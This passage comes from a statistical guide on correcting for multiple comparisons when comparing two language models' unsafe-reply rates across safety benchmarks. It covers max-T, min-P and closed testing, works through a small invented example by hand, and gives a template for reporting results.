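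2. For every flip from 0 to B, record the largest statistic among all K benchmarks.
3. Calculate the share of these B + 1 maxima that are at least as large as the observed statistic of the first benchmark. This share is its adjusted p-value.
4. Take the first benchmark out of play. For every flip, record the largest statistic among the remaining K − 1 benchmarks, and calculate the share that reach the observed statistic of the second benchmark. Continue in this way to the end of the list.
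5. Go down the list and raise any adjusted p-value that is smaller than the one before it to that earlier value.
6. Declare benchmarks different from the top of the list down, and stop at the first adjusted p-value above 0.05.

Step 5 is necessary because the comparison becomes less strict as benchmarks are removed. Without it, a benchmark with weaker evidence could get a smaller adjusted p-value than one with stronger evidence. The steps as written test whether B is worse. As before, using absolute values gives the two-sided version.

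The Python function below takes the same table of group sums as `npc_fisher` and draws the same signs when given the same seed and number of flips.

```python
def max_t(S, B=9999, seed=1):
    # first drop any benchmark whose group sums are all zero
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    signs = rng.choice([-1, 1], size=(B + 1, S.shape[0]))
    signs[0] = 1                               # flip 0: observed labelling
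    Z = np.round(signs @ S / np.sqrt((S**2).sum(axis=0)), 9)
    order = np.argsort(-Z[0])                  # strongest evidence first
    M = np.maximum.accumulate(Z[:, order[::-1]], axis=1)[:, ::-1]
    p = np.maximum.accumulate((M >= M[0]).mean(axis=0))
    adjusted = np.empty_like(p)
    adjusted[order] = p                        # back to the original order
    return adjusted
```

Dependence between benchmarks affects the correction through the maximum statistic. If two benchmarks are copies, their statistics are always equal, so the second never raises the maximum and the correction stays the same. Each unrelated benchmark adds a separate chance of a large maximum, which makes the correction stricter. The table below shows the p-value that the strongest remaining benchmark needs to be declared different, assuming normally distributed statistics with the same correlation between every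 pair.

| Correlation | 20 benchmarks in play | 10 benchmarks in play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0051 |
| 0.5 | 0.0041 | 0.0072 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Holm, any correlation | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The gain over Holm's procedure is negligible for independent benchmarks, modest at a correlation of 0.5, and large only when benchmarks are near-duplicates.

Max-T has another advantage when safety benchmarks produce few failures. If the models differ on only G prompt groups of a benchmark, that benchmark's standardised statistic cannot exceed √G under any flip. Suppose eight of the 20 benchmarks have at most six such groups, so their statistics cannot exceed 2.45. If the other twelve are independent, the largest statistic must reach about 2.63 to be significant, and none of the eight can reach that. Max-T then corrects for only twelve benchmarks, with a p-value threshold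 of 0.0043, while Holm's procedure still corrects for 20.

Max-T is also less sensitive than a Bonferroni-type correction to the number of flips. Dezeure, Bühlmann and Zhang (2016) point out in *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* that a Bonferroni-type correction depends on the far tails of the individual statistics, which are hard to estimate by resampling. With 9,999 flips, a p-value near Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0025 has a standard error of 0.0005, or 20% of its size. Max-T compares an adjusted p-value with 0.05, where the standard error is 0.002, or about 4%.

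Each flip acts on a whole prompt group, so the correction also allows for dependence between prompts within a group. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* uses the same approach for medical trials that randomise clusters of people, permuting the treatment labels of entire clusters.

### The min-P version

Comparing statistics directly is fair only if a given value, such as 2.8, is about equally surprising on every benchmark. Standardising largely achieves this, because under random flips every zₖ has a mean of exactly zero and a variance of exactly one.

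Even standardised statistics can have different null distributions if the evaluator uses different kinds of test. Suppose the plan tests harmful compliance in one direction and over-refusal in both, so the over-refusal benchmarks contribute absolute values. By chance, a standard normal statistic exceeds 2.8 about 0.26% of the time, and its absolute value does so twice as often. The procedure still controls the family-wise error rate, but each over-refusal benchmark is twice as likely as a compliance benchmark to produce a false finding. For similar reasons, Winkler and colleagues rule out taking the maximum over raw statistics when tests have different degrees of freedom.

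The min-P version avoids the problem by comparing p-values. The evaluator takes the p-values pₖᵦ from step 4 of nonparametric combination. The steps are then the same as for max-T, with the smallest p-value in play replacing the largest statistic:

adjusted p-value = share of flips b with min pₖᵦ ≤ observed p-value

Here the evaluator takes the minimum over the remaining benchmarks and again raises any value smaller than the one before it.

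The main drawback of min-P is ties. With 999 flips, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and on each benchmark the highest-ranked flip has it. Twenty unrelated benchmarks usually have 20 different highest-ranked flips, so about 20 of the 1,000 flips have a smallest p-value of 0.001. The first adjusted p-value therefore cannot fall much below 0.02, however strong the evidence is. With 199 flips, it could not fall much below 0.1, and the procedure would almost never find a difference. Max-T can reach 0.001 with 999 flips because its statistics rarely tie. With 9,999 flips, the limit for min-P is about 0.002, which is low enough for most purposes.

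Min-P also needs more memory and computing, because the evaluator has to store every statistic before ranking any of them, whereas max-T can process one flip at a time and keep a running count. The difference is trivial for 20 benchmarks. Like nonparametric combination, min-P needs only one round of flips, as *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) points out. Max-T with standardised statistics is probably the better default, and min-P the better choice for families that mix different kinds of test.

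### Why the step-down procedure has strong control

The proof uses closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976. Each subset of benchmarks has a joint null hypothesis that the models do not differ on any benchmark in it. The method tests every such hypothesis at the 0.05 level, without further correction. A benchmark counts as showing a difference only if the tests reject the joint hypothesis for every subset that contains it, including the benchmark by itself and the whole family.

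The benchmarks on which the models do not differ form a subset whose joint null hypothesis is true, so the test of that hypothesis rejects it with a probability of at most 0.05. Closed testing can falsely report a difference on one of these benchmarks only if it rejects this hypothesis, because the benchmark belongs to the subset. The probability of at least one false finding is therefore also at most 0.05. The evaluator doesn't need to know which benchmarks are in the subset, because closed testing tests every subset.

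Testing every subset is difficult because a family of K benchmarks has 2ᴷ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 1,023 for 10 benchmarks and 1,048,575 for 20. Max-T gets the same result with at most K tests. To see how, suppose the test for each subset rejects if the subset's largest observed statistic exceeds a critical value, set so that the subset's maximum exceeds it in no more than 5% of the flips.

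On any given flip, adding benchmarks to a subset can raise the maximum statistic but never lower it, so a subset's critical value is never higher than that of a larger set containing it. If benchmark 1 has the largest observed statistic in the family, and that statistic exceeds the critical value for the whole family, then it is also the largest in every subset that contains benchmark 1 and exceeds that subset's critical value. In a family of 20 benchmarks, one test therefore rejects the null hypothesis for all 524,288 subsets that contain benchmark 1.

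Benchmark 2 has the next-largest statistic. The subsets that contain both it and benchmark 1 are already settled. In the subsets that contain it but not benchmark 1, its statistic is the largest, and the highest critical value is the one for all 19 remaining benchmarks, so a single test settles these subsets too. Continuing down the list gives the step-down procedure.

#### What the subset tests require

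The shortcut requires each subset's test to remain valid when the models differ on benchmarks outside that subset. Westfall and Young assumed subset pivotality, which means that when the null hypotheses in a subset are true, the joint distribution of their statistics is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Under this assumption, the evaluator can judge every subset using flips of the whole table, which simulate no difference on any benchmark. Dezeure and colleagues point out that max-T needs only a weaker condition, that the distribution of the subset's maximum stays the same.

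Romano and Wolf give an example of what can go wrong without such a condition. Two independent statistics are both standard normal when there are no real effects. A real effect on the second makes the first much more variable, even though the first null hypothesis is still true. Critical values based on the case without effects are then far too low, and the probability of a false finding on the first test can approach 1/2. In another of their examples, a real effect makes the other statistic less variable. Subset pivotality fails there too, but the same critical values are only higher than necessary, so strong control still holds.

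Romano and Wolf therefore replace subset pivotality with two requirements:

- The critical value for a set of benchmarks must be at least as high as the one for the subset of true null hypotheses within it.
- The test of the joint hypothesis for that subset must have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

Using the same flips at every step guarantees the first requirement, because each maximum over a larger set is then at least as large as the corresponding maximum over a smaller one. Drawing new flips at each step could violate it by chance. Romano and Wolf prove that using the same flips controls the error rate exactly, without relying on large samples, even when the flips are a random sample.

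The second requirement is that each statistic use only its own benchmark's scores, as zₖ does, and that swapping the model labels leave the joint distribution of scores unchanged across all the benchmarks where the null hypotheses are true. The labels do not have to be exchangeable on the other benchmarks. The requirement can fail if the null hypotheses concern only average scores, or if the models have the same score distribution on each benchmark but different dependence between benchmarks. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* states that the Westfall–Young correction guarantees only weak control in general, and that subset pivotality is sufficient but not necessary for strong control.

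#### A more general principle

*The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) gives two conditions that together ensure a procedure has strong control, and the result covers Holm's procedure, max-T and closed testing. First, once the procedure has rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one, the chance of a false rejection at the next step must be at most 5%. Second, rejecting more hypotheses must never make it harder to reject the rest. These conditions are sufficient because, by the second, the thresholds are at least as strict when fewer hypotheses have been rejected.

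The principle also lets an evaluator use logical connections between benchmarks. Suppose a family contains an overall harmful-request score and the scores for the two policy areas that it averages. If the overall score is truly worse, at least one area must be worse, so at most one of the areas' null hypotheses can be true. Once the overall score's p-value is at or below Holm's first threshold of 0.05/3, the evaluator can test both areas at 0.05, whereas Holm's procedure would test the next hypothesis at 0.025.

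### How the list relates to the global test

The first step of min-P is nonparametric combination with Tippett's combining function. Both compare the smallest p-value across the benchmarks with the smallest p-values under the flips, so the global p-value equals the first adjusted p-value when the flips are the same. The first step of max-T is similar but uses the largest statistic as the combining function.

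An evaluator who uses one of these tests throughout will therefore identify at least one benchmark whenever they reject the global null hypothesis, a property statisticians call consonance. An evaluator who uses Fisher's function for the global test may get a significant global result but an empty list of differing benchmarks, or a list with one entry but a global p-value above 0.05.

The second case needs a rule in advance, because running two procedures at the 0.05 level can raise the overall chance of a false positive above 5%. A simple rule is to run max-T only if Fisher's test rejects. If the models do not differ on any benchmark, the evaluator can make a false claim only when Fisher's test rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. If they do differ somewhere, the global claim is true, and max-T limits the chance of any false entry in the list to 5%. But if Fisher's test misses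 a sharp decline on one benchmark, max-T never runs, so an evaluator who is most concerned about such declines should use max-T from the start.

### Closed testing with Fisher's function

The evaluator can also apply closed testing with Fisher's function for every subset. No simple ordering lets the evaluator skip subsets, because a subset without the strongest benchmark can still have strong combined evidence, and benchmarks that show no difference can dilute the evidence in a subset that includes it. For 20 benchmarks and 10,000 flips, testing every subset takes about ten billion additions, which an ordinary computer can handle, but each further benchmark doubles the work. Romano and Wolf mention a shortcut for Fisher combination tests that needs only K² evaluations.

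Fisher's function lacks consonance, so an evaluator can be confident that B is worse on at least one benchmark without being able to identify which. In the earlier example of twelve independent benchmarks that each have a p-value of 0.15, the function gives a global p-value of 0.005. But the evaluator can identify a benchmark through closed testing only if it is also significant by itself, and a p-value of 0.15 is not significant.

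The subset tests are still informative even though the list is empty. The table shows Fisher's combined p-value for subsets of these benchmarks, calculated with the textbook formula for independent tests.

| Benchmarks in the subset | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.041 |
| 12 | 0.005 |

The test rejects the joint null hypothesis for every subset of five or more benchmarks, so B cannot be "no worse" on five of them unless the test has made an error. With 95% confidence, then, at most four of the twelve null hypotheses are true, and B is worse on at least eight benchmarks. The evaluator cannot identify any one of those eight with confidence.

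#### Counting differences in a chosen set

The same reasoning works for any set S of benchmarks. The lower bound on the number that truly differ is

d(S) = |S| − max |V ∩ S|

where |S| is the number of benchmarks in S, and the maximum runs over every subset V whose joint null hypothesis the test does not reject. In the example, any six benchmarks include at least two on which B is worse, because an unrejected subset can contain at most four of them.

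With probability at least 95%, the bounds for all sets of benchmarks hold simultaneously, so none overstates the number of real differences. An evaluator can therefore look at the results, choose to focus on the five jailbreak benchmarks, and report that the models differ on at least three of them without further correction. The evaluator still has to choose the combining function before seeing the data.

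*Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (Vesely, Finos and Goeman, 2021) gives a method for calculating such bounds without testing every subset. The method works for any statistic that sums contributions from the individual tests, including Fisher's. For each flip, the evaluator subtracts each benchmark's flipped contribution from its observed one and adds up the differences across the subset. The test rejects the subset if this total is zero or less in at most 5% of the flips, counting the observed labelling as one of them.

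To bound the number of differences in the whole family, the shortcut checks all subsets of one size together. For subsets of size five, it adds up the five smallest margins on each flip. No subset of five can have a lower sum on that flip, so if these sums are positive in enough flips, the test must reject every subset of five. Twenty benchmarks then need 20 checks instead of more than a million. To bound the number in a smaller set S, the shortcut also requires a given number of the margins to come from S.

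The worst case can be too pessimistic, because it may use different benchmarks on different flips and so match no actual subset. When the check is inconclusive, the algorithm picks a benchmark with strong evidence, splits the subsets into those that include it and those that don't, and checks each group separately. Repeated splitting eventually gives the same answer as full closed testing. An evaluator who stops early still has a valid bound, but it may be lower than the data support. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with five hypotheses and six relabellings. The first pass shows that at least one of two chosen hypotheses is false, and one split confirms that full closed testing could not show more.

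Vesely and colleagues compared combining functions in simulations with 50 observations of 1,000 variables, using 200 relabellings. When real effects were rare, functions dominated by the smallest p-values gave the highest bounds. When effects were common, Fisher's function did best among the functions suited to that case. Counting only p-values below a cut-off usually helped, except when effects were very common. Calculations took between 0.04 and 20 seconds. They consider 200 relabellings generally sufficient at the 0.05 level, but with only 20 benchmarks there is little reason to use fewer than several thousand. Their R package, sumSome, implements the method.

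#### Which version to use

Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019), in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*, proved that any method with guarantees of this kind is either equivalent to a closed testing procedure or worse than one, meaning that the closed procedure's bound is always at least as high and sometimes higher. For methods that only produce a list of individual findings, they cite an earlier result that the best procedures must also be consonant.

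If the evaluator wants a list, closed testing with Fisher's function therefore wastes some of its rejections on joint hypotheses that lead to no individual finding, and a consonant method such as max-T is a more natural choice. A max-T list also gives a bound for any set of benchmarks, which is the number of benchmarks in the set that are on the list. For the twelve benchmarks with p-values of 0.15, that bound would be zero, while Fisher's function gives eight. Fisher's function is more useful when the evaluator expects many small declines and can act on a statement about a whole domain, but it gives little help to a developer deciding which benchmark to investigate first.

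### How close max-T comes to the best threshold

Meinshausen and colleagues studied how much an evaluator loses by estimating the correction from the data. They compared the Westfall–Young threshold with an "oracle" threshold, which could be computed only by someone who knew which null hypotheses are true and exactly how their p-values depend on one another. The oracle threshold is the most lenient single p-value threshold that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. They proved that, as the number of tests grows without limit, the Westfall–Young threshold becomes at least as lenient as the oracle threshold for any error rate slightly below 5%.

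Besides valid tests and exchangeability, the theorem has three main conditions:

- The tests with true null hypotheses fall into blocks that are independent of one another, although tests within a block can depend on one another in any way.
- The number of real differences is small compared with the number of blocks.
- The largest block is small compared with the square root of the number of blocks.

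These conditions suit genetics, where a study may test thousands of genes and expect a few to matter. A safety suite of 20 benchmarks in five domains is far from meeting them. Each block has four benchmarks, which is more than the square root of the number of blocks, about 2.2. A new model may differ from its predecessor on half the benchmarks, and an AI judge that grades all of them can make the blocks dependent. The theorem also covers only the single-step version, which uses the first threshold for every test, and it takes the choice of statistic as given. It supports the method in general but does not show that max-T is nearly optimal for comparing two AI models.

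The same paper's simulations are somewhat closer to practice. Meinshausen and colleagues compared two groups of 50 observations on 100 to 10,000 correlated variables, ten of which had real effects. The Westfall–Young method found 20% to 250% more of the real effects than Holm's procedure, and the gains were largest with many tests and high correlations. Its power was very close to the oracle's. When correlation faded with distance between variables, its family-wise error rate was 3% to 4%, compared with less than 2% for Bonferroni's correction. With separate blocks of correlated variables, the Westfall–Young rate was 4% to 7%, and the researchers attribute the excess over 5% to the finite number of simulations.

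Stepping down made almost no difference in these simulations, because removing ten tests from a family of thousands barely changes the correction. It matters more in a small family with many real differences. If ten of 20 independent benchmarks have already shown a significant difference, the p-value threshold for the next one is 0.0051 with stepping down and 0.0026 without it.

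## A small example computed by hand

The data in this section are invented and small enough to check by hand. Two models, A and B, answer harmful requests on six topics, and the prompts on each topic form one prompt group. Four benchmarks cover these topics. H1 contains direct requests for harmful help, H2 puts similar requests inside role-plays, H3 translates them into other languages, and H4 gives them to a coding agent. Each benchmark has ten prompts per group, or 60 in total. Each entry is a group sum, the number of unsafe replies from model B minus the number from model A.

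| Prompt group | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The evaluator wants to know whether B is worse on any benchmark, and if so on which, so every test is one-sided. Six groups have 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, few enough to list. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, uses an example of the same size, with six pairs of maize plants from an experiment by Charles Darwin. In 1935, before computers, Ronald Fisher analysed all 15 of Darwin's pairs, which have 32,768 patterns.

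### The four partial tests

Apart from their signs, every column has the same six entries: 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. All four benchmarks therefore have the same null distribution, which the evaluator needs to compute only once.

H1 is the easiest column to use because all its entries are positive. Reversing a group's sign lowers the total by twice that group's entry. The evaluator gets a total of 10 by reversing one of the two groups with an entry of 1, and a total of 8 by reversing either group with an entry of 2 or both groups with an entry of 1. Continuing this way gives the following counts.

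| Total | Flips with exactly this total | Flips with at least this total | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 7 | 19 | 0.297 |

The partial p-values are 1/64 for H1 and H2, 3/64 for H3 and 19/64 for H4. At the 0.05 level, a result is significant if at most three of the 64 flips match or exceed it, because 3/64 is 0.047 and 4/64 is 0.0625. Without a correction for multiple tests, the evaluator would report H1, H2 and H3 as significant.

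These p-values omit the 1s in the earlier formula because a full list of flips already includes the observed labelling, as *How do my distributions differ?* explains. Adding the 1s would raise the p-value for H1 from 0.016 to 2/65, or 0.031.

### The global test

For the combined tests, the evaluator applies each flip to all four columns at once. Only eight of the 64 flips give a total of 10 or more on any benchmark, and most of the remaining calculations use only these eight.

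| Groups reversed | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Product of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 57 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 333 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2,592 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4,104 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 4,860 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | −6 | 12,528 |
| 2 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 13,357 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 10 | 289,710 |

The last column is the product of the counts in each row, a shortcut for Fisher's combining function. Fisher's function is large when the product of the p-values is small, and every p-value here is a count divided by 64, so the evaluator can multiply the counts instead. For the observed data, the product is 1 × 1 × 3 × 19 = 57. In the row for group 6, the totals of 10, 10, 12 and 0 have counts of 3, 3, 1 and 37, whose product is 333.

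No other flip has a product as small as 57. The table shows this for seven of them. The remaining 56 have no total above 8, so each count is at least 6 and each product is at least 6⁴ = 1,296. Only the observed labelling has a product of 57 or less, so the global p-value is 1/64, or 0.016.

Fisher's textbook formula gives a much smaller p-value. The combined number is −2 ln(57/64⁴), or 25.2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0014 on the chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom. The formula assumes independence, but across the 64 flips the correlation between the totals is 0.93 for H1 and H2, 0.89 for H2 and H3, and 0.86 for H1 and H3. Chance alone would produce the observed arrangement once in 64 times, so 0.0014 is about eleven times too small.

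Flipping each benchmark separately would be a worse mistake. It would give 64⁴ combinations of flips, almost 17 million, and 843 of them would have a product of 57 or less, so the p-value would be 0.00005.

Tippett's function uses only the smallest p-value. The observed minimum is 1/64, and a flip matches it only if it gives a total of 12 on some benchmark. Three of the 64 flips do this. Reversing no groups gives 12 on H1 and H2, reversing group 6 gives 12 on H3, and reversing groups 2 and 5 gives 12 on H4. The global p-value is therefore 3/64, or 0.047.

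The textbook formula for Tippett's test, which Winkler and colleagues give for independent tests, yields a p-value of 1 − (1 − 1/64)⁴, or 0.061. Allowing for dependence therefore weakens the evidence under Fisher's function and strengthens it under Tippett's. Tippett's formula is too strict here because it assumes four separate chances of an extreme result when there are effectively fewer.

### Which benchmarks differ

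The evaluator would normally standardise the totals for max-T. That is unnecessary here because the squared entries in each column sum to 28, so standardising would divide every total by the same number, √28, and would not change any comparison.

1. H1 and H2 tie for the largest total, so the evaluator can take either first. With all four benchmarks in play, three flips give a total of 12 somewhere. The adjusted p-value for H1 is 3/64, or 0.047.
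2. With H1 out of play, the same three flips still give a 12 on H2, H3 or H4. The adjusted p-value for H2 is also 0.047.
3. With only H3 and H4 in play, the evaluator counts the flips with a total of at least 10 on either. Six rows of the table qualify, all except those for group 4 alone and group 5 alone. The adjusted p-value for H3 is 6/64, or 0.094.
4. H4 is now alone, and its adjusted p-value is its own p-value, 19/64, or 0.297.

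Holm's procedure needs only the partial p-values. It multiplies them, from smallest to largest, by 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives 4/64, 3/64, 6/64 and 19/64. An adjusted p-value cannot be smaller than the one before it, so the evaluator raises the second to 4/64, and H1 and H2 both have an adjusted p-value of 4/64, or 0.0625.

Such ties are common with Holm's procedure. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for comparing language models, reports one in a comparison of nine models on a knowledge test. Three pairs of models had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because the procedure carried the largest value forward. The paper recommends using Holm-adjusted p-values to decide which comparisons are significant, not to measure precisely the evidence for each one.

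Closed testing with Fisher's function takes more work because there are 15 subsets of benchmarks to test. A benchmark's adjusted p-value is the largest p-value among the eight subsets that contain it.

| Benchmark | Subset with the largest p-value | Flips matching the observed product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | H1 and H3, or H1 and H4 | 2 | 0.031 |
| H2 | H2 and H4 | 3 | 0.047 |
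| H3 | H3 and H4 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| H4 | H4 alone | 19 | 0.297 |

For example, the subset of H2 and H4 has an observed product of 1 × 19 = 19. Reversing group 2 gives totals of 8 and 10, with counts of 6 and 3, so the product is 18. Reversing groups 2 and 5 gives totals of 4 and 12 and a product of 19 × 1 = 19. Including the observed labelling, three flips have products no larger than the observed 19.

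H1 does slightly better than H2, although both total 12. The entry for group 2 is 3 on H1 and 2 on H2, so reversing that group lowers the total more on H1. The product for H1 and H4 is then 12 × 3 = 36, which is too large to match 19.

The full results are as follows.

| Result | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unsafe replies by B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Partial p-value | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.297 |
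| Holm, adjusted | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.094 | 0.297 |
| Max-T, adjusted | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.297 |
| Closed testing with Fisher, adjusted | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.0625 | 0.297 |

At the 0.05 level, max-T and closed testing both identify H1 and H2, and Holm's procedure identifies nothing.

### Where the gain over Holm comes from

Each benchmark reaches its maximum total of 12 on exactly one of the 64 flips. Holm's procedure gives H1 an adjusted p-value of 4/64, which covers the case where these are four different flips. Max-T uses the number of distinct flips on which any benchmark reaches 12. H1 and H2 reach it on the same flip, so there are three distinct flips and the p-value is 3/64. At the third step, H3 and H4 each have three flips with a total of at least 10, none in common, so both methods give 6/64.

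A single flip therefore determines whether there are two findings or none. The example also exaggerates the advantage of max-T, because Holm's procedure could not have identified any difference, whatever the data. Its first threshold with four benchmarks is 0.0125, and the smallest p-value that six groups can produce is 0.0156. If there were a seventh group in which B was also worse on H1 and H2, the partial p-values for H1 and H2 would be 1/128, and Holm's procedure would identify both.

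Hemerik compares max-T with Holm's procedure on two real datasets. The first comparison tests whether fuel economy is related to ten other characteristics of cars, using five car models and all 120 permutations. At a threshold of 0.1, max-T finds two relationships and Holm's procedure finds none. The second comparison is more informative because it uses 71 samples of bacteria and 4,088 genes. Max-T makes 74 findings there, and Holm's procedure makes 53. Both datasets contain strongly dependent measurements, like the invented one.

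### How the plan affects the result

Suppose the evaluator had left H4 out of the family. Only two flips would then give a total of 12 on any benchmark, so the adjusted p-values for H1 and H2 would fall to 2/64. H3 would be alone at the last step, with an adjusted p-value of 3/64. Both max-T and Holm's procedure would therefore identify all three benchmarks. Leaving out H4 changes the family but not the data on H3, which is why the evaluator has to fix the family in advance.

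Suppose instead that the evaluator had planned to look for differences in either direction. Totals of −12 would then count as much as totals of 12, so for every flip counted before, the opposite flip would count too. Fisher's global p-value would double to 2/64, or 0.031, which is still significant. The first adjusted p-value under max-T would double to 6/64, or 0.094. The evaluator could say that the models differ, but not on which benchmark.

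The findings are also fragile. On H2, B gave one more unsafe reply than A in group 6. If B had instead given one fewer than A, the total for H2 would be 10 and its adjusted p-value under max-T would be 0.094, the same as for H3. Changing two of the 120 replies on that benchmark would therefore remove H2 from the list of findings.

The evaluator can check these results by computer by running the two Python functions from earlier sections with a full list of flips. In each function, the last line below replaces the line that draws random signs.

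```python
from itertools import product

S = np.array([[3, 3, 2, 2], [3, 2, 3, -3], [2, 3, 3, 1],
              [2, 1, 1, 3], [1, 2, 2, -1], [1, 1, -1, 2]])
signs = np.array(list(product([1, -1], repeat=6)))   # call with B=63
```

### A model report

An evaluator should report enough detail for readers to judge the result and repeat the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before running any tests, and to refer to it in their report. The guide is mainly about testing capabilities, but this advice applies equally to safety comparisons. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a Canadian government department, also recommends reporting the method, the model versions and settings, the uncertainty, the limitations and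 any conflicts of interest.

The report should also state which unit was swapped, because readers cannot tell from the p-values. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that accounting for related questions made standard errors about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large.

ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. The evaluator can get a one-sided limit from the same 64 flips by subtracting a larger and larger excess from every group until the partial test stops rejecting. On H1, subtracting anything less than 1 leaves all six entries positive, so the p-value stays at 1/64. Subtracting 1 leaves 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Flipping the signs of the two zeros doesn't change the total, so four flips now match the observed total and the p-value is 0.0625. The lower limit is therefore one extra unsafe reply per ten prompts, or 10 percentage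 points. Like the earlier margins, this limit assumes that the differences are symmetric around the true excess.

The table below shows how to report the invented result. The evaluator planned to run Fisher's test first and max-T only if Fisher's test rejected the null hypothesis.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Does model B give more unsafe replies than model A on at least one benchmark, and if so, on which? |
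| Family | H1, H2, H3 and H4, chosen before either model answered a prompt. All tests are one-sided at the 0.05 level. |
| Data | 60 prompts per benchmark, one reply per model to each prompt, with the same judge for both models. |
| Unit swapped | The topic. Each of the six topics has ten prompts on every benchmark, and all 40 are swapped together. |
| Flips | All 64 sign patterns, applied to the four benchmarks at once. |
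| Combining function | Fisher's for the global test, followed by step-down max-T for individual benchmarks. |
| Effect sizes | B's unsafe replies rose by 20 percentage points on H1, 20 on H2, 17 on H3 and 7 on H4. The 95% lower limits, not corrected for multiple benchmarks, are +10, +10, +5 and −10. |
| Global p-value | 1/64 = 0.016 |
| Adjusted p-values | H1 0.047, H2 0.047, H3 0.094, H4 0.297 |
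| Supported conclusion | B is less safe than A on H1 and H2, for topics like these six. The procedure puts a false entry on the list in at most 5% of comparisons. |
| Unsupported conclusions | That B is as safe as A on H3 or H4; that B is less safe overall; that the training method used for B makes models less safe. |

The entry for H3 is the easiest to misread because its increase is nearly as large as those on H1 and H2, and its uncorrected lower limit is above zero. The evidence is too weak to put H3 on a list with a 5% error limit, but a developer would have good reason to test it again with more prompts.

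Hemerik points out that the 5% is the chance of a false finding over all uses of the procedure, including those that find nothing. A list with at least one entry therefore does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being correct. For example, if the models did not differ on any benchmark, every such list would be wrong.

Six prompt groups are too few for real use. A benchmark here needs a total of 12 to be significant under max-T, which requires B to be worse on every topic. H3 missed significance because B did better on one topic, by a single reply. A family of 20 benchmarks would need at least nine groups for any partial p-value to reach Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0025, and even then B would have to be worse in all nine. A real comparison should have dozens of groups, and preferably hundreds, to detect a decline that affects only some topics.

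## When the error guarantee fails and how to check

A report like the one above limits false findings to 5% only under three conditions. Swapping the model labels must leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged on the benchmarks where the models do not differ, the judge must treat both models alike, and the evaluator must have fixed the plan before seeing the results. The p-values do not show whether one of these conditions has failed.

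### Equal averages without exchangeability

Exchangeability is stricter than equal averages, and the gap between the two can produce false alarms.

On a single yes-or-no benchmark with independent prompts, equal average scores are enough to satisfy the permutation test's symmetry assumption. The score difference on each prompt can only be −1, 0 or +1, so if it averages zero, +1 and −1 are equally likely, and reversing the sign doesn't change the distribution.

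Sums over prompt groups can be asymmetric even when both models fail equally often on every prompt. Suppose each group has three prompts. In a quarter of the groups, only B fails, and it fails on all three prompts. In the rest, only A fails, on one prompt chosen at random. Each model then fails on any given prompt a quarter of the time, but B's failures minus A's in a group equal +3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. With five groups, all five sums are −1 in 0.75⁵, or 24%, of comparisons. A one-sided test for B being safer then gives a p-value of 1/32, so the evaluator would wrongly report an improvement in 24% of comparisons.

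The same thing can happen across benchmarks when each one is symmetric by itself. Suppose a prompt group has one prompt on each of two benchmarks, with these score differences:

| Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

On each benchmark, +1 and −1 both have a probability of 0.2. But B's failures occur on both benchmarks together, while A's occur on only one at a time, so swapping the labels would turn (+1, +1) into (−1, −1), which never occurs.

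Suppose the evaluator adds the two totals, as in the direct combining function, and tests whether B is safer. Groups with no difference on either benchmark have no effect. Every other group adds +2 with probability 1/3 or −1 with probability 2/3. The table shows how often the test rejects at the 0.05 level.

| Groups with a difference | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 10.4% |
| 20 | 6.0% |
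| 50 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 4.6% |

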